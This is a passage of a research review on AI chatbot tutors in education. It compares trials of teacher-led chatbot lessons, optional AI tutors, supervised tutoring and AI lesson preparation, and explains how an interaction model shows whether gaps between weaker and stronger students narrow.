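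The Swiss trial provides little evidence about students like Tom. Its participants were graduate students who averaged between 45% and 62% on the tests before each lab. Even they got less done in their first session with the Socratic tutor. Brender and colleagues did not report whether the students with the lowest scores gained as much as the rest.

The Turkish results are more encouraging about hints than about open questions. Students with below-median grades did far better during practice with the hints than with books, so they could evidently use them. But besides asking questions, their chatbot had information about likely mistakes, told students when they were wrong and could reveal the next step if they were still stuck. The students had also just had a lesson on the topic. Practising this way did not raise their exam marks above those of similar students who had practised with books.

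*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes a programme for struggling students from disadvantaged backgrounds. The AI was not allowed to give answers and focused on strategy and reflection. The paper concludes that such a design can help students manage their own learning. The programme also included online mentoring, so it is hard to say how such students would manage with only a chatbot that asks questions.

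None of these trials compared a tutor that only asks questions with one that gives more help after each failed attempt, among students who had scored low on a test of the subject. Until one does, the tutor that gives more help is the safer choice for novices. It could begin by asking Tom something he can answer from the worksheet, such as where the ball starts. If he made no progress, it could show him the full solution for a ball thrown up at 10 metres per second from a 15-metre roof, which lands after 3 seconds, and then ask which numbers differ in his own problem.

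## Teacher-led lessons compared with access alone

Even a well-designed AI tutor can't help a student who never opens it or gives up after its first question. A teacher can build the chatbot into a lesson so that everyone uses it and someone may notice when a student is stuck. In trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, students who had sessions like these learned more than students who didn't, but the students who started ahead gained the most. In Tennessee, students could ask an AI tutor for help during practice but mostly didn't, and their scores rose only slightly. At the University of Maryland, instructors added an AI assistant to their courses, and grades fell. The four trials differ in too many ways to show how much the teachers affected the results.

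### Sessions that teachers led

In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested after-school English sessions for students aged about 15 at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Over six weeks in 2024, students could attend twelve 90-minute sessions in groups of about 30. Each pair of students shared a computer and used Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4.

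In the first session, teachers showed students how Copilot worked and warned them about over-reliance and invented facts. Each later session covered one topic from the English curriculum. The teacher opened with a prompt, taken from a guide, that asked Copilot to act as a tutor and not simply give answers. Each pair of students then continued the conversation as they liked. The teacher walked around to keep them on the topic, and had a list of follow-up questions for pairs who needed them. At the end, students discussed what they had learned and what had been difficult.

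About half of the eligible students asked to join, and the researchers held a lottery for places. Students who lost the lottery had only their normal lessons. On a final pencil-and-paper test of English, AI and computer skills, students who won a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those who lost. The sessions had given the winners a chance to practise the AI and computer skills. On the English questions alone, the difference was 0.24 standard deviations. The winners also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's own English exam, which covered more material than the sessions had.

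Half of the students without a place missed the final test, as did 36% of those with one. Allowing for these uneven losses still puts the English effect between 0.20 and 0.24. The results depend more on one large school, which had a third of the places. Without it, the overall effect falls from 0.31 to 0.16. Girls appeared to gain about 0.42 standard deviations more than boys, but De Simone and colleagues advise caution because one girls-only school had been doing worse than the others before the sessions began.

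The trial in Sierra Leone was a fairer comparison, because both groups had the same number of mathematics lessons. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and the education technology organisation Fab AI, reports on 1,763 students in grades 7 and 8, in 48 classrooms at 12 schools. The researchers randomly chose about half the classrooms within each school and grade. For eight weeks in late 2025, teachers in those classrooms used Google's chatbot, Gemini, in two of the four weekly lessons, while the other classrooms kept their usual lessons. Students could use Gemini only in its Guided Learning mode, in which it mostly responds with questions and hints.

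Before each Gemini lesson, the teacher had to set objectives, write the first prompts for students to type, and draft the beginnings of further questions to put on the board. The lesson itself had four steps:

1. The teacher introduced the objectives and checked what students already knew.
2. Students worked with Gemini in pairs. One typed while the other took notes and helped to think, and they swapped roles the next lesson. The teacher went from pair to pair, helping those who struggled to ask a good question.
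3. The class discussed what they had learned.
4. The teacher summed up the main points.

All this had to fit into about 45 minutes. Every teacher, including those in the comparison classrooms, had taken the same one-day training before the researchers chose the classrooms.

An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the mathematics tests. By the end, students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49.

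Both research teams also convert their results into years of schooling. The six-week programme in Nigeria comes to 1.5 to 2 years, and the eight-week programme in Sierra Leone to 1.2 to 1.7 years. These figures are so high because students in these countries typically learn little in a year. Both conversions imply that a normal year of school raises scores by only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations.

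### Larger gains for students who started ahead

The table shows how much students at different starting levels gained from the sessions, in standard deviations. The researchers estimated these gains by assuming that they change linearly with the starting score.

| | One SD below average at the start | Average at the start | One SD above average at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria (English, AI and computer skills combined) | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
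| Sierra Leone (mathematics) | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

In Sierra Leone, the gain for weaker students is so small that it could easily be zero. The gap between students also stayed wider in the Gemini classrooms. A student who began one standard deviation ahead of a classmate finished about 0.38 standard deviations ahead there, compared with about 0.19 in ordinary lessons. Leads shrank in both groups partly because luck on the first test doesn't carry over to the second.

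In Sierra Leone, Gemini classes scored 0.35 standard deviations higher than ordinary classes in grade 8, but 0.08 lower in grade 7. Grade 8 covers the same topics as grade 7 in more depth, so its students had probably seen most of them before. The difference between the grades therefore fits the idea that students need some prior knowledge to benefit. But only 16 of the classrooms were in grade 7, so differences between teachers or classes could also explain the result.

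The estimates in the table suggest that weaker students gained about a third as much from the Nigerian sessions as stronger ones. De Simone and colleagues say that the sessions helped students at every starting level, because low, middling and high final scores were all higher among students with a place than among those without. This evidence is less direct than the table's estimates, since higher final scores at the low end don't show that the students who began with low scores improved.

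### Google's stake in the Sierra Leone trial

Google makes Gemini, and its staff helped design the trial and write the report. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, and the Gates Foundation supported the work. Google therefore has more to gain from a good result than an independent research team would.

To reduce bias, the researchers registered their plan publicly in advance, and Oxford MeasurEd scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini. Google and Fab AI also published results unfavourable to their product, including the tiny gains of weaker students and the lower scores in grade 7. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026), Google's public announcement of the results, Zoubin Ghahramani acknowledges that stronger students benefited most.

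The evidence on how students used the chatbot is less independent, because the researchers had another Gemini model sort the conversations. Under that sorting, conversations aimed mainly at getting solutions fell from 25% of messages in the first week to 6% in the last. Students may have learned to use a chatbot better, or they may have found that Guided Learning rarely gave solutions. The trial had no comparison group that used Gemini in some other way, so it cannot separate these explanations.

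### Tutors that students could ignore

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years. Students who were behind in mathematics already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight with a teacher or specialist. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website that matched exercises to each student's latest test scores.

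The website included an AI tutor, Khanmigo, that asked questions and gave hints but withheld answers. For most of the trial, students had to open its chat window or click on a suggested request to get help. Teachers ran the session, followed students' progress on a dashboard and could adjust the exercises. Students in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which included small-group teaching, worksheets and other mathematics software without an AI tutor.

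On the district's regular mathematics test, students in the Khan Academy grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations more per year, and about 0.08 more in the second year, when they practised more. These averages include students who had caught up and left the remedial sessions. For students who took part throughout the second year, Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, says that the nonprofit did not design or run the trial. He also focuses on the 0.14 estimate, although it is more than twice the average effect.

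Students who started further behind gained about as much as the rest. This is only weak evidence that the programme helped everyone equally, because nearly all the students started behind. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a difference that is large compared with the small average gain.

Almost every student (96%) sent Khanmigo at least one message, but in the second year the typical student sent none on two-thirds of practice days. Even when students made a mistake in an exercise, they asked for help only 17% of the time. Of the messages students sent, 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions and 24% were clicks on suggested requests. About one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Partway through the second year, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but students did not use it noticeably more.

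Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the gains came mainly from practice. For each hour of practice, students gained about as much as earlier research had found for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that a keen student could already use the technology as a good tutor, but that most don't.

Students at the University of Maryland could also ignore their AI assistant. According to Barshay's *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026), the university had developed the assistant for its own courses, and the provost wanted it tested before offering it to all 40,000 students. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, describes a trial with 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates in autumn 2025. The researchers randomly chose half of the instructors to add the assistant to their courses.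 It ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials selected by the instructor, who could also choose whether it taught directly or acted as a tutor.

Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, with weaker statistical evidence. Participation in online discussions, quizzes and assignments was also 0.90 standard deviations lower, and students visited the course website on fewer days.

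About three-quarters of students' requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions. Another 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work. Students who used the assistant were more likely than non-users to say they had asked their instructor fewer questions. These results suggest that the assistant replaced some of students' usual learning activities.

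Final grades, however, are an imperfect measure of unaided performance because they can include homework and participation. Students who skip quizzes may lose marks without knowing any less. Instructors also mark their own courses, and with only 30 of them, chance differences in teaching or marking could matter. The drop in participation is surprisingly large, given that it is averaged over whole classes, including students who never used the assistant. Instructors with the assistant may have run their course websites differently.

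The trial provides little evidence about novices. Estimated losses in grades were more than twice as large among first-generation students, whose parents did not go to college, as among other students. But family background is a poor guide to what a student knows about a particular subject. Students with the lowest high-school grades generally used the assistant more than others, but Liu and colleagues found little clear evidence that its effects differed between groups, apart from the difference for first-generation students.

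### Why the contrast does not isolate the teacher

These four trials don't establish that chatbots work only when teachers lead. None of them compared students who used a chatbot in a teacher-led lesson with similar students who used the same chatbot for the same time without one.

| | What students with the chatbot also had | What the comparison group had |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Up to 18 extra hours of English, with a teacher and ready-made prompts | Normal lessons only |
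| Sierra Leone | Planned lessons with pair work and discussion | Ordinary lessons for the same number of hours |
| Tennessee | Exercises matched to their level | Small-group teaching, worksheets or other software |
| Maryland | Their usual course | The same or a similar course |

In Nigeria, the extra time could explain part of the gain. De Simone and colleagues doubt it explains the whole gain, because other research has found that human tutoring does little outside very small groups. They still recommend trials with more comparison groups to separate the effects of time, teacher and chatbot. In Sierra Leone, the extra planning, pair work and discussion might have improved lessons even without Gemini. The researchers could have tested this by having some classes follow the same four steps with a textbook.

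The Tennessee students also had a teacher, in a much smaller group than those in Sierra Leone, so a teacher's presence alone can't explain why the results differed. The difference more plausibly comes from what the teachers did with the chatbot. In the two African trials, they made it the main activity and told students how to begin, while in Tennessee it was an optional extra to the exercises.

Students in Sierra Leone also spent more time with their chatbot. Gemini classes averaged about 15 hours in nine weeks. The Tennessee students spent about 11 hours on Khan Academy in the whole second year, and chatted with Khanmigo for only part of that. At that year's rate of gain per hour, 15 hours on Khan Academy would have raised scores by about 0.12 standard deviations, roughly half the gain in Sierra Leone. So time alone probably doesn't explain the difference, though a standard deviation may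 not represent the same amount of learning in both places.

The comparison groups also differed. Sierra Leone has too few qualified teachers, so ordinary lessons there may have been easier to improve on than small-group remedial teaching in Tennessee. The Maryland students were adults taking courses in many subjects, and they could use the assistant whenever they liked. Most could presumably also use public chatbots, whether or not they had the assistant.

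In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues assigned elementary-school students to use an AI reading tutor either alone or with an adult who encouraged them but did not teach. Nearly half of the students without an adult never used it, and the rest averaged 2 to 5 minutes a week, although the plan was for two 30-minute sessions, according to LA School Report. Oreopoulos and Low report that the adults increased use but did not raise achievement. Getting students to use a chatbot may therefore not raise achievement unless someone also teaches them.

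The AI itself may also help, at least when it is part of the exercise. In the same Tennessee district, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, randomly assigned more than 6,000 students to use a mathematics practice program with or without AI help. Students with AI help worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered more of them correctly. On a test a week later, results were most promising for students who had to master each exercise before moving on, though even those were only marginally significant.

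A trial without chatbots gives better evidence for adult support. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, by Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, reports on a trial in 83 government boarding schools in India. All the schools had Khan Academy, so the trial tested the effect of supervised support rather than access. It found large gains from the support. This makes it more plausible that the teachers in Nigeria and Sierra Leone mattered, but supervising fixed exercises differs from leading a lesson with a chatbot.

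Teachers may also help by assigning specific problems. Barshay describes an Arizona school district where teachers chose which problems students would solve with an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins. About half of the 6,000 students solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less or not at all. Students were not randomly assigned to use the tutor more, so those who did may have scored higher because they were more motivated.

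### What teachers took over from students

The African lessons probably raised scores partly because teachers did some of the work that students otherwise have to do alone. The teacher chooses the topic and writes the first prompt, so Tom doesn't have to work out what he finds difficult and turn it into a question. During the class discussion, he can find out that he has misunderstood something. Because the chatbot is part of the lesson, he can't just stop when he has an answer.

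Suppose Tom's class is working on the ball problem. The teacher might have every pair begin by asking the chatbot for help finding the ball's height at different times when it starts from the roof. Tom would then have a sensible first question that included the 25 metres, without either student having to notice that the roof mattered.

The sessions may also have improved the teaching. Teachers in Sierra Leone told the researchers that they had learned new ways to explain familiar topics by using Gemini. One had always told students to "put a zero" in a number and learned that the zero is called a placeholder. If teachers used what they learned in their other lessons, students could have benefited from Gemini without using it themselves. Some teachers also taught comparison classes, so scores there might have risen too, which would have made the measured effect smaller.

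### Why stronger students still gained more

A teacher's first prompt starts a conversation, but the student has to continue it. In Sierra Leone, 76% of Gemini's messages contained a question meant to guide the student. Mara could answer most of these questions, but if Tom couldn't, he would need the teacher's help, and several other students might need it at the same time.

The classes in Sierra Leone had about 35 students, who worked in pairs. A teacher who spent the whole 45 minutes going from pair to pair could give each pair about two and a half minutes. Some teachers found the demand hard to manage, and one described students calling for help "from all angles". The same teacher said that most of the children struggled to read and understand the chatbot's replies.

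The trial found little evidence that poor reading explains why weaker students gained less. Google and Fab AI tested students' English reading beforehand, and weak readers gained about as much from the lessons as better readers did. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a difference as large as the one between students with weaker and stronger mathematics. Google and Fab AI still suspect that reading is a barrier. Eleven teachers mentioned problems with reading or writing, and three said that Gemini's replies were too long.

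This suggests that prior knowledge of mathematics mattered more than reading, although working in pairs may have hidden reading problems, since one student could read for both. One teacher said that some students did not know their multiplication tables. A student like that could read a question about ratios without difficulty and still be unable to answer it.

Some students may also have struggled because they were unfamiliar with computers. Two teachers in Sierra Leone said that students had trouble typing or using the devices. In Nigeria, students from better-off homes gained more, and De Simone and colleagues heard that many poorer students had hardly used a computer before. If this is the main problem, the gap should shrink as students catch up in a longer programme, but neither trial lasted long enough to show whether it does.

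Attendance explains very little of the difference in gains in Nigeria. Students who had scored one standard deviation higher on an earlier exam attended about a third of a day more. Each day of attendance corresponded to about 0.03 standard deviations on the final test, so the extra attendance would account for about 0.01 of the 0.15 difference.

Working in pairs may have favoured stronger students. Nine teachers in Sierra Leone described pairing a stronger student with a weaker one so that one could help the other. This could work well if the stronger student explained each step. But the stronger student could also get most of the practice by answering Gemini's questions while the weaker one took notes. The researchers couldn't tell which happened, because students shared devices and the chat records didn't show who was typing.

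A first prompt written for the whole class may have the same effect. A prompt that asks for help with grade 7 ratios suits students who already understand fractions and multiplication, but Tom might need to start with those. Teachers in Sierra Leone checked what students knew at the start of each lesson and could have used the answers to give weaker pairs an easier first prompt. Neither trial tested whether this would have helped those pairs keep up.

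## How the teacher's work changes

Preparing an easier first prompt for Tom's pair adds to a teacher's work. Chatbots create other new jobs, such as deciding when students may use one and stepping in when its questions don't help. AI can also do some of a teacher's existing work, such as writing worksheets. In an American trial, weaker tutors taught better when AI suggested replies during a session. In a Turkish trial, students of weaker teachers learned less when those teachers had an AI assistant, which the teachers used mainly to prepare materials.

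### Deciding when students use the chatbot

Teachers could withhold the chatbot until students know the basics. Li suggested this after finding that planted errors most harmed people who knew little statistics. The undergraduates in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* had AI from the start on unfamiliar topics, and they learned more and enjoyed it more than students without AI. But they also had a reliable text to read, and neither study compared early with late access.

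Some chatbots can harm learning even when a teacher covers the topic first. In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, a teacher reviewed the topic before every practice session, but students who practiced with plain GPT-4 still did worse on the exam than students who practiced with books.

Teachers can also have students attempt an answer before the chatbot helps. *Empowering ChatGPT with guidance mechanism in blended learning* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a ten-week chemistry course for first-year students in Taiwan. The study randomly assigned 61 students to use either the ordinary ChatGPT app or a version that required them to answer before it gave a hint. The two groups began with similar averages on a 100-point multiple-choice test, 62.0 and 63.3. At the end of the course, students who had to try first averaged 79.7, and the others averaged 74.7. On another test a few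 weeks later, the averages were 75.9 and 69.3.

The hints may explain more of the Taiwanese gain than the first attempt does. Besides requiring an attempt, the special version withheld answers and kept a log of past questions for students to review. Kumar and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the attempt, because all their students had a chatbot instructed to withhold solutions and only some had to try first. Those who had to try first did no better on the exam than the others.

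The Taiwanese researchers left the role of prior knowledge to future work. In their example, a student trying to write a balanced equation for burning propane gets the substances right but the quantities wrong, and a hint leads the student to count the atoms on each side. But Tom might have nothing to submit for the ball problem. His teacher could ask for a smaller attempt, such as writing down where the ball starts, how fast it is moving and what he has to find. Tom can do that from the worksheet, and his first message would then include the 25 metres.

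A third option is to use the chatbot only in certain parts of a lesson. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT as cognitive scaffolding in 5E-based science instruction*, studied two Vietnamese classes of 40 ninth-grade students with the same teacher. Both classes followed a common five-phase plan for science lessons: engage, explore, explain, elaborate and evaluate. One class used ChatGPT in the explore phase, to ask questions and form hypotheses, and in the elaborate phase, to test and improve their solutions. The teacher led the other three phases. The second class had no chatbot.

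After adjustment for earlier scores, the ChatGPT class averaged 7.05 for problem-solving and the other class averaged 6.31. The clearest difference was in evaluating and improving a solution (2.43 and 2.09). Scores for understanding the problem were similar (2.28 and 2.16). Le and colleagues suggest that understanding a problem depends on prior knowledge and direct work on the task, which a chatbot may not change much. If so, novices need their teacher most at the start, when they are trying to understand the problem.

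This is weak evidence, because any other difference between the two classes could have produced the same result. Le and colleagues also don't say whether students could use ChatGPT during the final assessment. No class used ChatGPT throughout the lesson, so the study can't show that limiting it to two phases was better.

### Supervising an AI tutor

A teacher can check a chatbot's messages before students see them. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi tried this with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). Eedi runs a website for practising mathematics, and LearnLM is a model trained for tutoring.

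Students who got the first question on a topic wrong received help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to get written hints and 74 to chat with a tutor. For each chat, the software chose at random whether a human tutor worked alone or supervised LearnLM. In supervised chats, LearnLM drafted each message and the tutor sent, edited or replaced it.

The 17 tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. They rarely had to correct mistakes, since only five drafts contained factual errors. Of their edits, 44.3% changed the pace of the conversation, 33.6% made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% changed its tone. LearnLM was instructed to guide students with questions, and it often kept asking them after a student had solved the problem or lost patience. When one student found the right answer, LearnLM drafted a message asking the student to explain it, and the tutor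 sent a short explanation instead.

| Help after a mistake | Got the same question right on the second try | Got the first question on the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The last column is the better measure of learning, because students had just discussed the question in the middle column. On that measure, supervised LearnLM was 5.5 percentage points ahead of human tutors, with a plausible range from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 ahead. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the comparison covers about 700 chats but only 74 students, and the analysis does not appear to account for counting the same students many times.

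Google and Eedi did not test LearnLM without a supervisor, so the trial doesn't show how much the tutors' edits helped. They also did not report results by students' starting level. To adapt to novices, the software gave LearnLM each student's predicted quiz score, with an instruction to use brief, simple language if the prediction was below 50%.

A small trial in which qualified teachers approved every message can't prove that AI can safely match one-to-one tutoring at a price everyone can afford, although Eedi's chief executive called the research "the first definitive proof" of this in the company's announcement. Eedi has planned larger trials in the United States and Britain.

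Supervising every message also saves only a modest amount of time. After the trial, six tutors took part in a simulation with six others playing students. A tutor could manage an average of 2.3 conversations at once alone and 3.5 when supervising LearnLM. But supervised conversations took longer, so the estimated number per hour rose only from about 35 to 41. If 30 students in a class all chatted at once, the school would need about nine tutors to supervise LearnLM. A classroom teacher would have to choose whose conversations to follow. Judging by the tutors' edits, it would probably be more useful to look for students who are stuck or frustrated than for factual mistakes.

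### Getting help from AI while teaching

AI can also advise tutors while they handle the conversation with the student. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) studied 783 tutors at a company that teaches by online chat. Their 1,013 students were in grades 3 to 6 in a southern American school district, and all had scored below grade level. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the tutors a button to press when a student made a mistake. The AI then suggested three replies, which the tutor could edit, replace or ignore.

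Students passed the short end-of-lesson test in 66% of sessions when their tutor had the button, and in 62% when the tutor did not. The gains were larger with weaker tutors. The pass rate rose from 56% to 65% for students of the tutors with the lowest company ratings, and from 61% to 68% for students of the least experienced tutors. These students then did as well as students of better tutors who had no AI help. Tutors with the button more often asked students to explain their thinking and less often gave vague encouragement such as "good try".

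The trial lasted about two months and found no significant improvement in end-of-year test scores. An improvement would have been hard to detect because students kept switching between tutors with and without the button. Wang and colleagues also compared results by the tutors' ability but not by the students'. Some tutors said that the suggestions were "too smart" for the children's grade and that they had to simplify them. If a tutor sent such a suggestion unchanged, the weakest students would probably be the first to have trouble understanding it.

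More recent work suggests that AI can improve teaching as well as save time. Three of the five tutors interviewed after the Eedi trial said they had learned from LearnLM's drafts. One, who used to work out students' misconceptions herself, noticed that LearnLM drafted questions about why students had chosen their answers. Fesler and colleagues conclude in their review that AI support can be particularly effective for less experienced and lower-rated tutors, though they probably base this partly on the Tutor CoPilot trial.

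### Using AI to prepare lessons and mark work

AI help with preparation had less encouraging results. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, reports a trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a chain of private schools in Turkey. The Hechinger Report covered the trial in July 2026 in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*. The researchers gave an AI assistant to a randomly chosen group of teachers, while the others taught as usual. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and followed the national curriculum. Over ten weeks, teachers used it mainly to write lecture notes, exercises and exams.

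Students whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation was 0.11 standard deviations lower than other students', while average exam results did not change. But among students of weaker teachers, achievement fell by 0.13 standard deviations and confidence by 0.18, according to the educational psychologist Paul Kirschner in *Efficient ≠ Good*.

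The researchers identified weaker teachers by their students' pre-trial marks. Some of these may have been good teachers with weak classes, so the losses could partly reflect how the assistant affected weaker students. Either way, students with low marks were more likely to be in the classes that did worse with the assistant. The exams came from outside the schools, so differences in teachers' marking cannot explain the result.

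The cause of the losses is less clear. Other teachers were free to use AI tools too, so the trial compares one particular assistant with whatever teachers chose. The researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers revise what AI gives them and weaker ones use it unchanged. The records are consistent with this but don't establish it. About two-thirds of conversations were requests for materials, far fewer were about students' misconceptions or adapting a lesson, and the typical conversation contained only two messages from the teacher.

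Kirschner argues that preparing a lesson is how teachers work out what their students already know and what will confuse them. While writing the ball problem, Tom's teacher might realise that some students will forget the roof. A teacher who asked AI for ten problems on vertical motion could get good problems without realising this.

Fesler and colleagues report that teachers who prepared lessons with AI spent less time on planning without lowering lesson quality. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Turkish results, because a lesson can be sound and still interest students less. But careful revision may use up the time saved. Sungu, who uses AI to make games and polls for his university classes, says in FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* that fixing the output takes as much time as AI saves.

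How teachers use AI may matter more than how much they use it. Keppler and Snyder (2024), in *Teachers who leverage AI for guidance and lesson plans feel more effective*, followed 24 American teachers for a school year. Only those who used AI both to produce materials and to think about how to teach a topic felt they were getting more done. The sample was small, the gains were self-reported, and the study did not measure what students learned.

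None of these trials tested AI marking on its own. In the one American district covered by American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026), teachers seem to use AI less for marking than for planning. AI marking calls for caution even if the marks are accurate, because a teacher who reads the homework can see that Tom and five others answered 4 seconds, and can start the next lesson with the roof. If AI does the marking, the teacher needs some other way to find that out.

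### Where the teacher's attention goes

Novices have the most to lose if teachers become less attentive, because they are the least able to diagnose their own difficulties or judge a chatbot's reply. They would also benefit most if AI gave teachers more time for them. Suppose 30 students work on problems for 20 minutes. A teacher who divides the time equally has 40 seconds for each student. If 20 of the students need only a chatbot's help, the teacher has two minutes for each of the other ten.

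For that to happen, the teacher has to know which ten students need help and then spend the time on them. None of the trials measured whether teachers did so. Helping students use the chatbot can take up that time, as some teachers in Sierra Leone found. Students may also come to the teacher less, as some users of the University of Maryland's AI assistant reported, and novices who stop asking questions are harder for the teacher to notice.

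The timing of AI help may partly explain why it benefited weak tutors in the American trial but harmed classes with weak teachers in the Turkish one. Tutor CoPilot gave suggestions after a student had made a mistake, and the tutor had to choose one that suited that student. The Turkish teachers mostly asked for materials before the lesson, when there was no mistake to respond to, and could use them without thinking about any particular student. This explanation is a guess, because the trials also differed in country, age group and how they measured learning. But it suggests that teachers can most safely use AI to save time on tasks that don't involve thinking about students, such as formatting worksheets.

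### What teachers need to know

The tutors in the Eedi trial had skills that many teachers are still developing. All 17 were qualified teachers with at least three years' experience, and ten had taught for more than ten years. They could tell when a student had understood enough to move on, and they knew the mathematics well enough to replace a draft mid-conversation. The website also showed them the misconception behind each wrong answer, which a teacher using an ordinary chatbot would have to work out alone.

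Teachers therefore need much of the same knowledge as before. To help Tom, his teacher has to see what mistake led to an answer of 4 seconds and recognise when another question will not help him. Teachers now also need to know how the particular chatbot behaves, for example whether it gives the answer when a student insists.

The teachers received fairly little training. Those in Sierra Leone had one day, and those in Keppler and Snyder's study had a single session. The tutors in the American trial had more. Their company had already trained all of them to respond to mistakes without giving away the answer, and those with the AI button then received extra training in how to use it. None of these studies compared different amounts of training, so they can't show how much is enough.

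Around eight in ten American schoolteachers said they had received no formal guidance on applying AI tools in their work, according to a survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation reported in Axios' *AI's education explosion leaves teachers in the dark* (2026). The survey also found that 69% had received none on using AI for one-to-one teaching or tutoring. EdTech Hub's *How Is AI Upgrading Teachers Roles in Low and Middle Income Countries* (2026) recommends investing in teachers' professional development in poorer countries, where classes are often overcrowded and materials scarce.

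A short course could start with tasks teachers already do. Teachers might read a real conversation in which a student is stuck, choose the message at which they would have stepped in, and write what they would have said. They could also mark where their weakest students would go wrong in an AI-written worksheet. Both exercises would give teachers practice in the judgements that the Eedi tutors made and that the Turkish teachers may have skipped, though no trial has yet tested whether such practice helps novices.

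## How to tell whether a gap has narrowed

To find out whether guidance helped novices catch up, researchers have to compare its effect on novices with its effect on other students, and they need a lot of students in the study.

Strong studies of any kind are still rare. Fesler and colleagues found 20 strong papers among more than 800 for their 2026 review at Stanford University, but none tested effects on students in American schools. They collected papers up to October 2025, before the Tennessee trial came out. Much of the research involved adults or a single short session. Dang and Nguyen point out that experiments on AI in education have mostly measured average effects, which don't show which students gain.

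### The interaction model

Researchers usually test for a change in the gap with one equation:

score = *a* + *b*(guidance) + *c*(prior knowledge) + *d*(guidance × prior knowledge)

The score comes from an unaided test at the end. Guidance is 1 for students who had it and 0 for students who used the same chatbot without it. Prior knowledge is a student's score on a test before the lesson, in standard deviations above or below the average. Suppose Tom's prior knowledge is −1 and Mara's is +1.

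The researchers estimate the four letters from the data. With a test scored out of 100, they might get these values:

- *a* = 60, the score of an average student without guidance.
- *b* = 5, the points that guidance adds for an average student.
- *c* = 10, the lead that one extra standard deviation of prior knowledge gives a student without guidance.
- *d* = −3, the change in the effect of guidance with each extra standard deviation of prior knowledge.

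Without guidance, Tom scores 60 − 10 = 50 and Mara scores 60 + 10 = 70. With guidance, Tom scores 60 + 5 − 10 + 3 = 58. His last term is positive because his prior knowledge and *d* are both negative. Mara scores 60 + 5 + 10 − 3 = 72. The table shows the results for other values of *d*.

| | Tom | Mara | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Guidance, *d* = −3 | 58 | 72 | 14 |
| Guidance, *d* = 0 | 55 | 75 | 20 |
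| Guidance, *d* = +3 | 52 | 78 | 26 |

Guidance helps both students in every case, and the average student always gains 5 points. The gap narrows only if *d* is negative.

A study needs an unguided group to estimate *d*, because luck on the first test makes the weakest students in any class seem to catch up a little even without guidance.

The meaning of *b* depends on how researchers code prior knowledge. If they code novices as 0 and stronger students as 1, *b* is the effect on novices, not the average effect.

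*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) used the same equation with 1,174 adults in Argentina. The study tested the effect of access to an AI assistant rather than guidance, and compared people by education rather than prior knowledge. Participants had to work out what was going wrong at a business and write a reply to their boss. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher. AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834, so *d* was −0.408. The gap with AI was therefore about 0.14, about a quarter of the gap without it.

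### Why most trials cannot find *d*

If researchers repeated a trial with new students, they would get a different estimate each time by chance, and the standard error measures how much these estimates typically vary. In a trial that assigns half of its *N* students to guidance, the standard error of the average effect is about 2/√*N* standard deviations. With 108 students in each group (*N* = 216), it is 0.14. The Middlebury trial, with 211 students, was about this size.

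To estimate how much the effect of guidance differs between novices and stronger students, the researchers split each group in half by prior knowledge, which leaves four groups of 54. They calculate the effect for each kind of student and subtract one from the other. The standard error doubles to 4/√*N*, or 0.27, because each average comes from half as many students and the result combines the errors of four averages instead of two.

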